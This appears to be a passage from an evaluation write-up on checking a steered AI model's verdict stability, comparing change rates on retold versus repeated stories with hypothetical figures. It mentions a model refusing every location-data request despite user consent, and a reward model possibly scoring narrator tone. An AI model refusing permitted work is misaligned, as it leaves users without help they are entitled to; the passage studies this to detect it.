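The fourth check matters as much as the others, because a model that refuses every request about location data would pass every stability test. If the users have already agreed, the assistant should simply write the code.

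The comparison between the two models should use the rate of changed verdicts on retellings minus the rate on repeats. Suppose the unsteered model changes its verdict on 8% of repeats and 14% of retellings, and the steered model on 9% and 21%. Retelling then accounts for about 6 percentage points of change in the unsteered model and 12 in the steered one. The steered model's verdicts would depend more on who tells the story, even if experts preferred its answers in the blind comparison, and the developer should check whether the reward model has learned to score the narrator's tone.
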